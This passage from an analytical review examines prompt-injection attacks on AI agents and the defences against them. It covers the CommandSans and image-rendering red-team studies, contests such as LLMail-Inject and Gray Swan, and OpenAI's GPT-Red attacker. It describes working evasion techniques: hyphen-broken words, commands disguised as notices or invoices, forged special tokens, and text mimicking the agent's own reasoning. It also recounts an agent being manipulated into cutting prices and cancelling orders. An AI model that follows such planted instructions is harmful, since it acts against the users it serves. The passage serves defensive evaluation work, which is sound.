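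The paper prints one successful email for each of the two goals, so the ASR measured over goals was 100%. Two goals and one user request are a tiny sample, but this measure is closer to what a mailbox owner needs to know.

### Words broken up with punctuation

Das and colleagues describe only two successful strategies. All but one of the successful emails used the first, which was to write an ordinary order and insert punctuation into the important words, so that "forward" might become "for-ward". The classifier missed the altered words, but the agent still interpreted them correctly.

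The classifier labels text token by token, and a common word such as "forward" is often a single token that appeared in many instructions in its training data. "For-ward" is split into several tokens, and neither "for" nor "ward" suggests an instruction. The original training texts were ordinary requests, which rarely contain broken words. The researchers had also labelled only the first token of each word, so the classifier had little training in labelling later ones. The agent's model was presumably much larger and trained on far more text, including typing errors and words split across lines. It could infer a broken word's meaning from the rest of the email.

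Other research suggests that models vary in how well they handle split words. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives examples in which a model predicted wrongly when a word was split into several tokens, but correctly when a synonym replaced that word. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that language models can handle many unusual ways of splitting the same text. Neither paper tested a sanitiser, and the second changed only how the text was split, without adding punctuation.

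The weakness comes partly from using a small classifier, which cannot follow an attacker's orders but can interpret far less text than the agent can. An attacker can therefore write an order that the classifier misses and the agent follows. Removing all punctuation inside words before tagging would prevent some of these attacks, but it would damage email addresses, file names and ordinary hyphenated words. An attacker could also switch to misspellings.

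### A command disguised as a notice

The remaining successful email took a different approach, which Das and colleagues describe as rephrasing direct instructions as "third-party compliance rules". It looks like an automatic update from a recruitment system. It says that an attempt to cancel an interview has failed and the task has passed to the email agent, and it lists the recipient and wording of the cancellation like fields in a form.

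A token tagger has trouble with this because the instruction is implied by several statements together. An agent that reads the report "The cancellation has not gone out" and the rule "the email agent handles cancellations" may conclude that it should send the cancellation, although neither sentence tells it to. Developers want agents to draw such conclusions, since users rarely spell out every step. The tagger deletes tokens it classifies as part of an instruction, and here it may find few or none.

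GPT-4's labelling prompt did cover this possibility, as it included instructions to tag rules for the assistant and statements intended to make it act. But the classifier could learn only from its training examples, and collections of ordinary requests probably contain few commands disguised as paperwork.

The email only partly follows the strategy, because it contains a line explicitly labelled as an instruction to the agent and ends with a command. It therefore doesn't show that a text without any commands would have worked.

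Other evidence suggests that it could. *SoK* (2026), a catalogue of prompt injection techniques, lists statements of fact among the ways to evade a filter that looks for commands. *ClawSafety* (2026) compared three injections aimed at a workplace agent whose job included reporting discrepancies. The agent's model flagged both injections that ordered it to update a record, although one of its warnings repeated the attacker's false value. The third injection merely stated that something did not match, and it succeeded because the model gave no warning. These cases tested the model's own defences rather than a sanitiser, but a tagger that looks for commands would face the same difficulty.

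Teaching a tagger to delete such statements could make it delete legitimate text too. *PARSE* (2026), which proposes a sanitiser for professional documents, hypothesises that a tagger like CommandSans may wrongly delete legal and financial language such as "shall" and "management directs". The paper also reports no known tests of token tagging on attacks that imitate a professional document and contain no grammatical sign of an injection.

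Das and colleagues report that only one submission in 360 used the disguised notice, and they conclude that an attacker who has to avoid explicit instructions has far fewer options. This may be true, but the experts had already found an easier method, breaking up words, and so had little reason to spend time on disguises. The count would be stronger evidence if the experts had faced a version of the sanitiser that resisted broken-up words.

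### Why the benchmarks missed both weaknesses

The attacks in the five benchmarks that Das and colleagues used are mostly plain orders in normal spelling. BIPIA's attacks are also orders, though more varied than AgentDojo's stock message. A tagger that recognises plainly worded instructions can do well on all five benchmarks without being tested on broken-up words or fake status notices.

The classifier's recall, the share of instruction tokens it tagged, measures the difference more directly. Das and colleagues measured recall on tool outputs recorded during two benchmarks and during the red-team study, taking GPT-4's labels as correct.

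| Source of the tool outputs | Recall, original version | Recall, hardened version |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Agent Security Bench | 0.775 | 0.950 |
| Red-team study | 0.411 | 0.667 |

The original classifier found about three quarters of the instruction tokens in the benchmark texts, but only 41% of those the experts had written. Over 97% of its tags on the red-team texts were correct. Its true recall may have been lower, because GPT-4 may also have failed to label some of the disguised commands.

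A sanitiser that misses most of the instruction tokens can still stop most attacks. An order to forward a summary to an outside address fails if the sanitiser deletes the verb or the address, even if it leaves the rest. But this protection is fragile, because the experts could see which words had survived and build the next email from similar ones.

The hardened version found two thirds of the instruction tokens in the red-team texts. Das and colleagues credit its resistance to broken-up words to the random characters and web-page tags that they scattered through the training texts. Their own comparisons, which used the smaller of two classifier sizes, give this little support:

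| Training data | Recall on red-team texts |
|---|---|
| Original texts | 0.342 |
| Original texts, with random characters and tags | 0.203 |
| Original texts and tool outputs containing injections | 0.725 |
| The same, with random characters and tags | 0.712 |
| The same, with 460 texts resembling Agent Security Bench (the hardened version) | 0.667 |

The gain came from the examples of injections. Adding random characters lowered recall slightly when those examples were included and a great deal when they were not. The random characters may still have helped with the few emails that contained broken-up words, since the figures combine all the red-team texts. The last step improved results on the two benchmarks but worsened them on the experts' emails, so a developer who looked only at the benchmarks would have judged it an improvement.

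### What the 1.69% measures

Das and colleagues report an ASR of 1.69% for the hardened version, which they trained after the challenge. They do not explain how they obtained this figure, but one clue is that all three success rates correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 355 submissions. The percentages they report for successful attacks that a user would have failed to notice also fit these counts.

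| Set-up | Reported ASR over submissions | Inferred successes out of 355 | Inferred successes the user would not notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sanitiser | 34.37% | 122 | 38 |
| Original version | 2.82% | 10 | 2 |
| Hardened version | 1.69% | 6 | 3 |

The only shared total below 400 that fits all three success rates is 355, which also fits the three utility figures. The researchers probably replayed the same 355 emails through all three set-ups, since the number of attempts would almost certainly have differed if the experts had attacked each one separately. Nothing in the paper confirms this inference from the arithmetic.

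If that is right, the experts wrote their emails to beat the original version, and nobody revised them after seeing what the hardened version deleted. The 1.69% would then come from a fixed test, which shows that most of the old attacks no longer worked but gives little evidence about new ones. In the ICML benchmark, replayed attacks also did badly against models that live attackers could beat.

The inference also affects the undefended figure of 34.37%. If that figure includes emails in which the experts broke up words to get past the sanitiser, it probably understates what they could have done to an agent without one.

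The counts are also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the hardened version stopped every successful variant of the broken-word attack. The disguised notice got past both versions, which explains one of the six successes. In an appendix, Das and colleagues put such attacks at less than 1% of submissions, so they could explain three successes at most, leaving at least three unexplained. Agents can behave differently from run to run, so some emails may have failed in the challenge and worked in the replay. The hardened version may also have let through orders that the original deleted, as it did on BIPIA.

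### Seven experts against text turned into images

Zhang and colleagues describe their red team in much more detail. A specialist company supplied seven people with considerable experience of attacking AI systems, and they worked 144 hours in total. The exercise cost about $20,000, or roughly $139 an hour. The team attacked four models carrying out AgentDojo's bank tasks. For each attempt, an expert chose a user's task and an attacker's goal, wrote a text to plant, and sent it as text or as an image. The expert then saw the model's answer and the details of every tool call.

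The defence renders every tool output as a picture, because the software around the model cannot identify which ones an outsider wrote. The experts could write any text but had no control over the picture itself.

The red teams made 2,894 submissions, about one every three minutes. Of these, 386 succeeded against at least one model in at least one of the two forms. Zhang and colleagues pooled the 386 successful texts and counted a test case as broken if any of them worked. The resulting union ASR is a share of the 42 test cases, so it is not comparable with the 2.82% for CommandSans, which is a share of submissions.

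The table compares this with the fixed test, in which a case also counted as broken if any of seven prepared texts succeeded.

| Model | Fixed, text | Fixed, image | Human, text | Human, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 97.6% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 7.7% | 47.6% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 11.9% |

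With the image defence in place, none of the seven texts in the fixed test worked on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, but the experts broke 16.7% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 11.9% on Opus against the same defence. The fixed test used 130 cases from all four AgentDojo settings, while the experts' test used 42 from the bank setting and a far larger pool of texts. Some of the gap may come from easier cases or from the number of texts. But the researchers had chosen the seven fixed texts with care, keeping the ones that worked most consistently out of more than 30 that a coding agent had written and tested.

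The percentages for GPT-5.5 correspond to eight of 42 cases broken as text and seven as images, and those for Opus to six and five. With the defence, human attackers therefore broke one fewer case on each of the two strongest models. The number fell much more for Haiku, from 41 to three, and for GPT-5.4 mini, from 20 to nine.

With its normal instructions, Haiku tended to ask for clarification before moving money, and no attack in the reported trials succeeded. Zhang and colleagues added an instruction telling it that it had enough information to act. The change makes the comparison between text and images more informative, but it means that Haiku's 97.6% was measured on a less cautious assistant than the standard one.

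An attack also succeeded only if the model got every detail right, which is harder with images. In a separate transcription test, Haiku correctly copied only 92.7% of the words containing a digit or an address symbol, and models often miscounted the zeros in long account numbers. If a model tries to pay the attacker but garbles the account number, the attack counts as failed. When Zhang and colleagues counted such attempts as successes in the fixed test, GPT-5.4 mini's ASR on images rose from 7.7% to 12.3%. They do not report the same correction for the human attacks. An attacker could avoid the problem by choosing a short account number or a goal that needs no number.

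### The fake invoice

One of the experts' recurring strategies was to write an ordinary invoice with the attacker's instruction at the bottom, without telling the model to ignore its other instructions, play a role or accept a new authority. For one combination of task and goal, the same short invoice worked on all four models as text and on three of them as an image.

An agent that handles bills normally receives documents that lead to payments, so the attacker's request looks like part of the work. The disguised notice in the CommandSans challenge worked in a similar way. Both texts gave the agent a plausible business reason to act, and a filter that flagged such reasons would also flag much of a company's real correspondence.

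More elaborate texts sometimes did worse. Zhang and colleagues found that messages full of claims to authority often worked on Haiku or the GPT models but failed on Opus, while the plain invoice succeeded against Opus for four goals. On some of the harder Haiku cases, however, a version of about 1,700 characters with forged system markers succeeded where the short one had failed. Experts who tested only one model might have drawn the wrong conclusion about which kind of text is dangerous.

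### Adding the automated attacks

Zhang and colleagues also ran two automated attackers, one that learned short additions to a fixed text and one in which a language model proposed and revised whole texts. They pooled these attacks with the human ones and replayed them all against six models.

| Model | Union ASR, text | Union ASR, image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
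| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

Adding the automated attacks to the human ones did not raise the attack success rate for GPT-5.5 or Opus, but neither automated attacker had searched against those two models. Both had targeted GPT-5.4 mini, and adding their attacks raised its attack success rate on images from 21.4% to 31.0%. The defence barely helped Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

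The paper reports 45 cases for every model, but the percentages for the first four models fit 42. For example, 35 out of 42 is 83.3%, and no whole number of cases out of 45 gives that percentage. This too is an inference, and if correct it would change the results by only a few points.

The automated searches also showed why testers should attack the defence directly. On DirectInject, the researchers' benchmark of user-supplied documents, texts that a language model had optimised against Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini stopped working when rendered as images. When the search ran against images from the start, it found texts that succeeded in 10.7% of cases on Haiku and 7.1% on GPT-5.4 mini. Old attacks are still worth replaying, because on AgentDojo, texts optimised as text broke 21.3% of GPT-5.4 mini's cases when rendered as images, compared with 4.0% for texts found by searching on images.

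### What the images cost

Utility fell only slightly on most ordinary tasks. With no attack present, GPT-5.5 and Opus completed as many AgentDojo tasks from images as from text, and Haiku completed more from images (87.7%) than from text (80.8%). Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fell the most, from 100% to 90.8%. On a customer-service benchmark with long conversations, three models lost between 0.9 and 2.1 percentage points.

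The results were different for programming, where Zhang and colleagues gave the same three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. Kimi-K2.6 solved 65% with either format, but GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% to 56% and Haiku from 66% to 57%. To change a line of code, the agent had to quote the existing line exactly, so a single misread character made the edit fail. The share of Haiku's edits that failed this way rose from 0.8% to 37.4%, although Haiku could often try again.

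In a test on long tool outputs, Haiku completed 90% of tasks from text but only 14% when the whole output was one tall image, largely because the model's interface rejected images of that height. Splitting the output into pages raised the image completion rate to 99%. Providers charge more for an image than for the few words it may contain, and the cost per task rose by 26% to 55% on the two larger benchmarks.

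### Other sanitisers on the same attacks

Zhang and colleagues compared their defence with three others: DataFilter, the detector Data Sentinel, and PromptLocate, which tries to find and delete the injected passage. They used the 56 DirectInject cases and three texts that their automated search had found, separate from the seven in the fixed test. The table gives the union ASR on each model and the range of utility across the three.

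| Defence | ASR, GPT-5.4 mini | ASR, GPT-5.4 | ASR, Kimi-K2.6 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 87.5% | 71.4% | 96 to 99% |
| PromptLocate | 82.1% | 85.7% | 71.4% | 94 to 99% |
| Data Sentinel | 64.3% | 69.6% | 58.9% | not given |
| DataFilter | 32.1% | 12.5% | 17.9% | 87 to 88% |
| Image rendering | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 99 to 100% |

PromptLocate made almost no difference. DataFilter stopped most of the attacks, but it did much worse than in its designers' tests on AgentDojo, where the two strongest wrappers succeeded in at most 0.2% of cases. The comparison is inexact because DirectInject counts any call to the attacker's chosen tool, even with the wrong details. Still, three unfamiliar texts exposed a weakness that tests with the familiar wrappers had not.

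The table is less useful for ranking the defences because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, nobody optimised the three texts against each defence separately. Image rendering had an ASR of 3.6% here, but 17.8% for GPT-5.4 mini when the researchers pooled their two automated attackers on the same benchmark. DataFilter might also do worse under an automated search, as it did on AgentDojo.

### Other models and other pictures

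Two other studies confirm that the protection depends heavily on the model. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) tested 1,000 jailbreaks as text and as images. GPT-4o complied with 36% of them as text and at most 8% as images, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 47% and 22%. The small open model Qwen3-VL-4B complied at almost the same rate for both, 49% and 48%. The test was harsher in one respect than giving an agent its tool output as an image, because the user's message told the model to follow the instructions in the image.

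Liu and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker can try several wordings. They ranked a list of attacks and counted a document as broken if any of the first few worked. When the attacks told the model to add a line to its answer or change the answer's format, eight attempts nearly closed the gap between text and images on Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5-nano still resisted the attacks. Liu and colleagues did not revise attacks that failed, so a short fixed list was enough to remove most of the benefit on two of the three models.

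The appearance of the text also affects how well the defence works. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the type from 20 to 32 pixels, Qwen3-VL-8B followed instructions to replace its answer over 25 percentage points more often. Small, coarse type gave more protection but made the model worse at answering ordinary questions. Even at the default settings, Qwen's score on questions that required two separate passages was only 62% of its score with text input, while four of the other five models lost little or nothing.

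The defence may also weaken as models change. Zhang and colleagues trained three open models on about 12,000 harmless instructions presented as images, with no attacks among them. Afterwards, the models were 13 to 19 percentage points more likely to obey orders planted in images. Developers who want agents to operate computers from screenshots may give their models similar training. A company using this defence would therefore have to test it against attacks again whenever it changed the model.

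## Open competitions, and people compared with automated search

In an open competition, anyone can attack a system, usually for prize money, so the entrants can try far more ideas than a hired team. The seven experts who attacked image rendering for Zhang and colleagues made 2,894 submissions in 144 hours, whereas a public challenge run by Microsoft drew 461,640. But the organisers cannot control who enters or how hard each person works.

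Effort varies widely among users of Crucible, a website where people attack language models in set challenges. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users over 400 days. The median user made 18 attempts, while the busiest made 37,698, or about 18% of the total. The hardest challenge received 55,201 attempts, of which 0.03% succeeded. Across the site, only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried. The success rate per attempt in such a crowd depends heavily on how many beginners take part and how long people persist with the hardest problems.

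### A contest with hidden defences

Alongside their automated attacks, Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Its 40 challenges used tasks from AgentDojo and covered ten models and five defences. Competitors wrote a text to plant in a tool output, then watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded. The organisers gave the models false names and did not tell competitors that a defence might be running.

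A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens the competitor had used. The competitor with the highest total score won $8,000, and the competitor with the shortest successful text on each challenge won $200. Since a rival could take the $200 with a shorter text, people had a reason to keep working on challenges they had already beaten. To earn points, an attack also had to let the agent finish the user's task, a requirement that did not apply to the automated attacks.

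Competitors beat every challenge, producing 265 successful attacks against spotlighting, 178 against the defence that repeats the user's request, and 69 against MELON. They lacked the knowledge of the defences that Kerckhoffs's principle assumes attackers have, but they could see how the agent reacted to each attempt and revise their texts.

### Success rates that rose with a defence

For each defence, the organisers kept the task and the attacker's goal the same with the defence on and off, and calculated the share of submissions that succeeded. The table shows the results for spotlighting.

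| Model | ASR over submissions, no defence | ASR over submissions, spotlighting | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8% | 43.7% | +14.9 |
| Command A Reasoning | 20.5% | 32.8% | +12.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 10.7% | 21.4% | +10.7 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.2% | 0.9% | +0.7 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning | 0.5% | 0.4% | −0.1 |
| Grok 4 | 10.9% | 2.7% | −8.2 |

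Spotlighting appears to have made four of the six set-ups easier to attack. Across all five defences, attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it in 17 of 30 comparisons, less often in ten and equally often in three.

Attacks also succeeded more often with PromptGuard, a detector that can only block text. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 9.3% without it and 23.8% with it. Marks around a text could conceivably confuse a model and make it easier to fool, but blocking some attacks can't make the others more persuasive. The difference with PromptGuard therefore almost certainly came from who was attacking and what they submitted.

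The scoring could show a higher success rate against a defended agent than an undefended one, even if the defence stops some attacks. Suppose a competitor fails 60 times against the undefended agent before she finds an approach that works. She then submits 20 working versions of it, looking for the shortest. Her success rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. Next, she tries the same 20 texts on the defended agent, which stops eight of them. Her success rate there is 12 out of 20, or 60%, although the defence stopped 40% of her working attacks.

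Nobody has shown that competitors behaved this way, and other explanations are possible. For example, more skilled people may have chosen the defended challenges, or less skilled people may have given up on them sooner. Any of these behaviours would change the success rate even if the defence stayed the same, so readers cannot tell from the rates in these tables whether a defence helped or which defence was strongest.

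The tables also contain a few rates of 0.0%, though the paper says competitors beat every challenge. One success in more than 2,000 submissions would round to 0.0%, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

### Microsoft's email challenge

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge tested preprocessing defences more directly. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025, with 839 participants in all. The target was a simulated email assistant much like Anna's. Competitors wrote an email to the user, who then asked the assistant to summarise recent messages or answer a question about a particular topic. The attack succeeded if the assistant sent a specified message to an outside address. At the hardest of the four levels, that message had to include a profit forecast from another email.

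Competitors learned only which steps had worked, such as whether their email had escaped detection and whether the assistant had called the mail-sending tool. They never saw the assistant's answer. The organisers explained how each defence worked, but withheld the assistant's standing instructions, the tool's exact name and the exact marks used in spotlighting.

This was a stronger form of spotlighting than the delimiters that Nasr and colleagues describe. The software put marks with a random ending around the emails and replaced every space with a short random string. A competitor who understood the method still couldn't forge the marks, which is close to what Kerckhoffs's principle recommends.

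The first round also included three detectors. Prompt Shield is Microsoft's commercial text classifier. TaskTracker compares a model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails to see whether its task has changed. The third detector was a language model prompted to act as a judge. Some combinations used all the defences together. The assistant ran on either GPT-4o-mini or the smaller open model Phi-3.

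Less than 1% of the first round's submissions succeeded. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider this a poor measure of difficulty, because teams often worked for a long time on one combination of level, model and defence and then reused the winning text on others. They prefer the team success rate, meaning the share of teams that eventually beat a combination out of all those that attempted it. The table gives this rate for the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini.

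| Defence | Team success rate |
|---|---|
| Text classifier (Prompt Shield) | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% |
| Language model as judge | 31.8% |
| All of them together | 16.6% |

More than half the teams that attacked spotlighting beat it without knowing its random marks, because a model may still follow an instruction written between those marks. Many successful emails looked like ordinary work messages. One imitated a stressed colleague asking whether a confirmation had gone out.

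The contest had no combination without a defence, so the 52.9% does not show how much spotlighting helped. The rate may also come from a small number of teams. For instance, nine successes out of 17 would give this rate, and one more or one fewer would change it by about six percentage points.

Spotlighting looked much stronger with Phi-3. When the assistant had to read ten emails, almost no submissions got past the defence. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model could not make sense of text with so many marks in it. If so, it would probably have failed at the user's task too, and the low success rate would be weak evidence of security.

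### Removing special tokens

For the second round, the organisers added a sanitiser that removed special tokens from the input, because the leading teams in the first round had often used them. Special tokens mark where one speaker's turn ends and another's begins. An attacker who puts them in an email can make the rest of the email look like a new request from the user.

They also blocked close paraphrases of attacks from the first round and updated the detectors. In every combination, they used marks to separate the emails from the user's request. They added standing instructions that warned the model about injections. With all the defences running together, nobody successfully attacked GPT-4o-mini.

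This is an unusually good result for a defence whose attackers knew how it worked. But the organisers made all the changes at once, so nobody can tell how much the sanitiser contributed. The second round also lasted five weeks instead of eight, drew a quarter as many submissions, and left out the two harder levels, in which the assistant had to search for relevant emails.

The sanitiser's task was also much easier than that of CommandSans or DataFilter, because a model has a limited set of special tokens and a program can remove them all. An attacker might still gain something from text that resembles a special token, but can no longer use the real ones.

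The attacks also changed between the rounds. When the researchers replayed each round's successful tool-calling attacks against the original text classifier, it caught 60% from the first round and 43% from the second. A company that had tested the classifier only on the first round's attacks would have overestimated how well it worked against the second round's. The language model acting as judge caught over 96% of the attacks from both rounds.

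The LLMail-Inject collection is also a harder fixed test than the usual benchmarks. Fewer than 5% of attacks in earlier benchmarks worked on the injection-resistant model MetaSecAlign, but 32% of the replayed LLMail-Inject attacks did. The rate was 47% for GPT-5 mini and 23% for GPT-5. Nobody had revised these attacks for the new models, so live attackers could probably have done better.

### Gandalf and the Gray Swan contests

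Gandalf, a game made by the security company Lakera, has attracted a much larger crowd. Players try to get a language model to reveal a password, and the defences become stronger at each level. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) reports that more than a million players had submitted over 40 million prompts and password guesses since May 2023. The paper argues that a crowd produces varied attacks that adapt to the defences, and that fixed tests cannot capture such attacks. It describes red teaming by hand as laborious, and says automated attackers struggle to produce enough variety.

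Gandalf's defences are various classifiers and instructions to the model, so the game provides little evidence about sanitisers. Its players also write directly to the model and read its answers, which the stranger who emails Anna's assistant usually cannot do.

The security company Gray Swan runs contests that are closer to Anna's case. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people competed for money to make agents break their rules, sometimes over several turns. In one example, a user persuades a medical assistant to open another patient's records. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that this contest tested models without any external defences.

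A later Gray Swan contest focused on indirect injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, for a prize pool of $40,000. An attack had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. In one scenario, the attack had to make the agent mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

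Every model failed at least some of the time, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of scenarios in which competitors succeeded at least once was much higher, at 13 of 37 (35%) for Opus and all 37 for Gemini. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate throughout the contest, which suggests that competitors had not run out of effective attacks when it ended.

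The organisers asked companies to switch off any filters they normally ran, so these results do not show how well preprocessing works. They do show what kinds of attack a sanitiser would have to handle. The common strategy with the highest success rate was to write text that resembles the agent's own reasoning, so that the agent continues as if it had already decided to act. Such text can be phrased as a private thought instead of an order, so a sanitiser that looks for orders might miss it.

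A few people had a large influence on the results. One person submitted 63 nearly identical attacks telling the agent that it was inside a simulation, and together these worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Even with hundreds of participants, the contest might have produced quite different results without that person.

The researchers took the 44 collected attacks that had broken Opus, the strongest model, and replayed them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. None of the attacks collected against the much weaker Qwen3-VL-235B worked on Opus. A company choosing old attacks to replay may therefore find a few that beat a strong model more useful than many that beat a weak one.

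*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of Gray Swan's contest in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week public contest with large prizes for attacks on production agents, including the software that companies run around their models. Unlike the earlier Gray Swan contests, such a contest can test a sanitiser as part of a complete product.

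### Early comparisons of people and programs

Early research on jailbreaks suggested that people were better attackers than programs. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI found that people who built up a jailbreak over several turns could get past defences that had done well against automated single-message attacks. However, the people had more turns than the automated attacks, so the comparison doesn't show whether the extra turns or their greater ingenuity mattered more.

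The Crucible data, by contrast, seem to favour automation. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. But users chose their own methods, and people who can program an attack are probably more skilled and persistent than the average user. Mulla and colleagues also inferred automation from the logs, partly from the number of requests, so long sessions were more likely to be counted as automated. Even in automated attacks, people generally had to decide what to try.

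Nasr and colleagues compared their contestants with their automated search more directly, using 29 scenarios that both had attacked. Each scenario paired a defence on AgentDojo with a particular model.

| Attacker | Scenarios beaten |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, up to 800 queries | 69% |

The 100% figure counts a scenario as beaten if at least one person succeeded, while the search had only one run at each scenario. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of beating a scenario, the chance that at least one would succeed would be over 99%. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect the search to do much better with several fresh starts.

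Comparing the search with one person is fairer, but there is very little data for this. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The search beat two of them, and the third beat the search by only about two scenarios. People also put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, whereas the search had the same budget for each.

Other differences favoured the search, which could see a detector's confidence score, while the competitors did not know that a detector might be present. Human attackers still needed fewer attempts overall. The results show that in 2025 a crowd could find attacks that one run of a good search missed, but not that a typical expert was better than the search.

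### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI reported a much stronger automated attacker, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning to find injections. OpenAI trained it together with a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when a valid attack succeeded, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. It could test drafts on its target and read the response before submitting a final version.

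OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from the Gray Swan contest run by Dziemian and colleagues. Neither the scenarios nor the attackers' goals had appeared in GPT-Red's training. According to OpenAI's blog post *GPT-Red* (2026), the system succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

The 13% is hard to interpret. The blog post calls it a share of scenarios, while the paper describes the measure as an average attack success rate. If it is an average over individual human attacks, it cannot be compared with the 100% in Nasr and colleagues' study, which scored people by the best attack anyone found. GPT-Red could also concentrate on one known target, whereas the competitors had split their efforts among 13 models with hidden names.

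Even so, the gap is large, and another result from the same test supports it. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human average with a single untested attempt, and much better when it could try out drafts on the target. So by the middle of 2026, a general-purpose model could write injections about as good as the average contest entry, and training improved on that considerably.

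GPT-Red also succeeded against a working product, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent sets prices and takes orders through Slack. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the agent, then sent messages to the real one. In the successful attack, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

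### Do people still find what machines miss?

Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red's results do not show it is better than people in every respect, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it has not tried. In the Gray Swan test, the researchers chose in advance where the attacker could write and what the attack should achieve. None of these comparisons measured a human attacker's ability to find an unexpected way in, such as a file name or calendar entry that the sanitiser never checks.

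Automated attackers also tend to repeat the same kinds of attack. When Wallace and colleagues trained their attacker against a single defender in early experiments, it often settled on a narrow set of strategies. Training against several defenders with different weaknesses produced more variety. In November 2026, Zorz warned in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a larger collection of attacks may just contain more copies of the same one. Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI to address this problem.

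Human attackers also repeat themselves. The Gray Swan contest included 63 nearly identical attacks. People and automated search have also found some of the same kinds of attack. OpenAI describes text that imitates the target model's own reasoning as a new kind of attack discovered by an early version of GPT-Red, but human competitors in the Gray Swan contest used it in thousands of submissions.

The tests on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained to resist GPT-Red's attacks, leave the question open. When the researchers replayed the human attacks from the Gray Swan contest, none succeeded against the new model. GPT-Red, which could write new attacks, still succeeded in less than 4% of attempts. The replay doesn't rule out successful human attacks on GPT-5.6, because the people who wrote the original attacks couldn't revise them. GPT-Red's results may also be a poor guide to how the model would handle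 unfamiliar attacks from others, since it was trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

People probably have more to add in areas where GPT-Red has had less practice. Wallace and colleagues name attacks that use images, attacks that develop over several turns, and jailbreaks as three such areas. OpenAI says it will continue to use human and outside red teams.

For a fixed scenario and goal, the best automated attackers are now probably stronger than most people, and they can work through far more cases. But OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so sanitiser developers at other companies cannot run it. They can use general-purpose models, and human ideas can make those more useful. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort the successful attacks from their second round into 12 families and write 500 new ones. Without feedback or revision, 90 of the new attacks worked on GPT-5.4 mini and 10 on GPT-5.2.

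## What happened to text filters in real use

Researchers invited, paid or programmed the attackers in the tests described so far. Products in real use face people who attack for their own gain and keep at it for years. The longest record of such people adapting to text processing comes from email spam.

### How a spam filter scores a message

A word-based spam filter learns from messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. It counts how often each word appears in the two groups, then scores each new message:

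score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum, over the words in the message, of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

Here P(spam) is the share of all mail that is spam, and P(word | spam) is the share of spam that contains the word. The filter blocks a message whose score exceeds a threshold. Suppose "Viagra" appears in one spam message in 50 but one legitimate message in 5,000. It is 100 times as common in spam, so it adds 2 to the score in base-10 logarithms. If "meeting" is ten times as common in legitimate mail, it subtracts 1, and two such words cancel one "Viagra". This method is called naive Bayes because it treats the words as independent of one another.

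To lower a message's spam score, spammers disguised words that raised it and added words that reduced it. Computerworld's *Uh-oh* reports on a talk by John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile. His examples of disguised words included "V1agra" and the same word with a space after every letter. People could still read these spellings, but a filter looking for the normal word would miss them. Broken-up words got past CommandSans for much the same reason.

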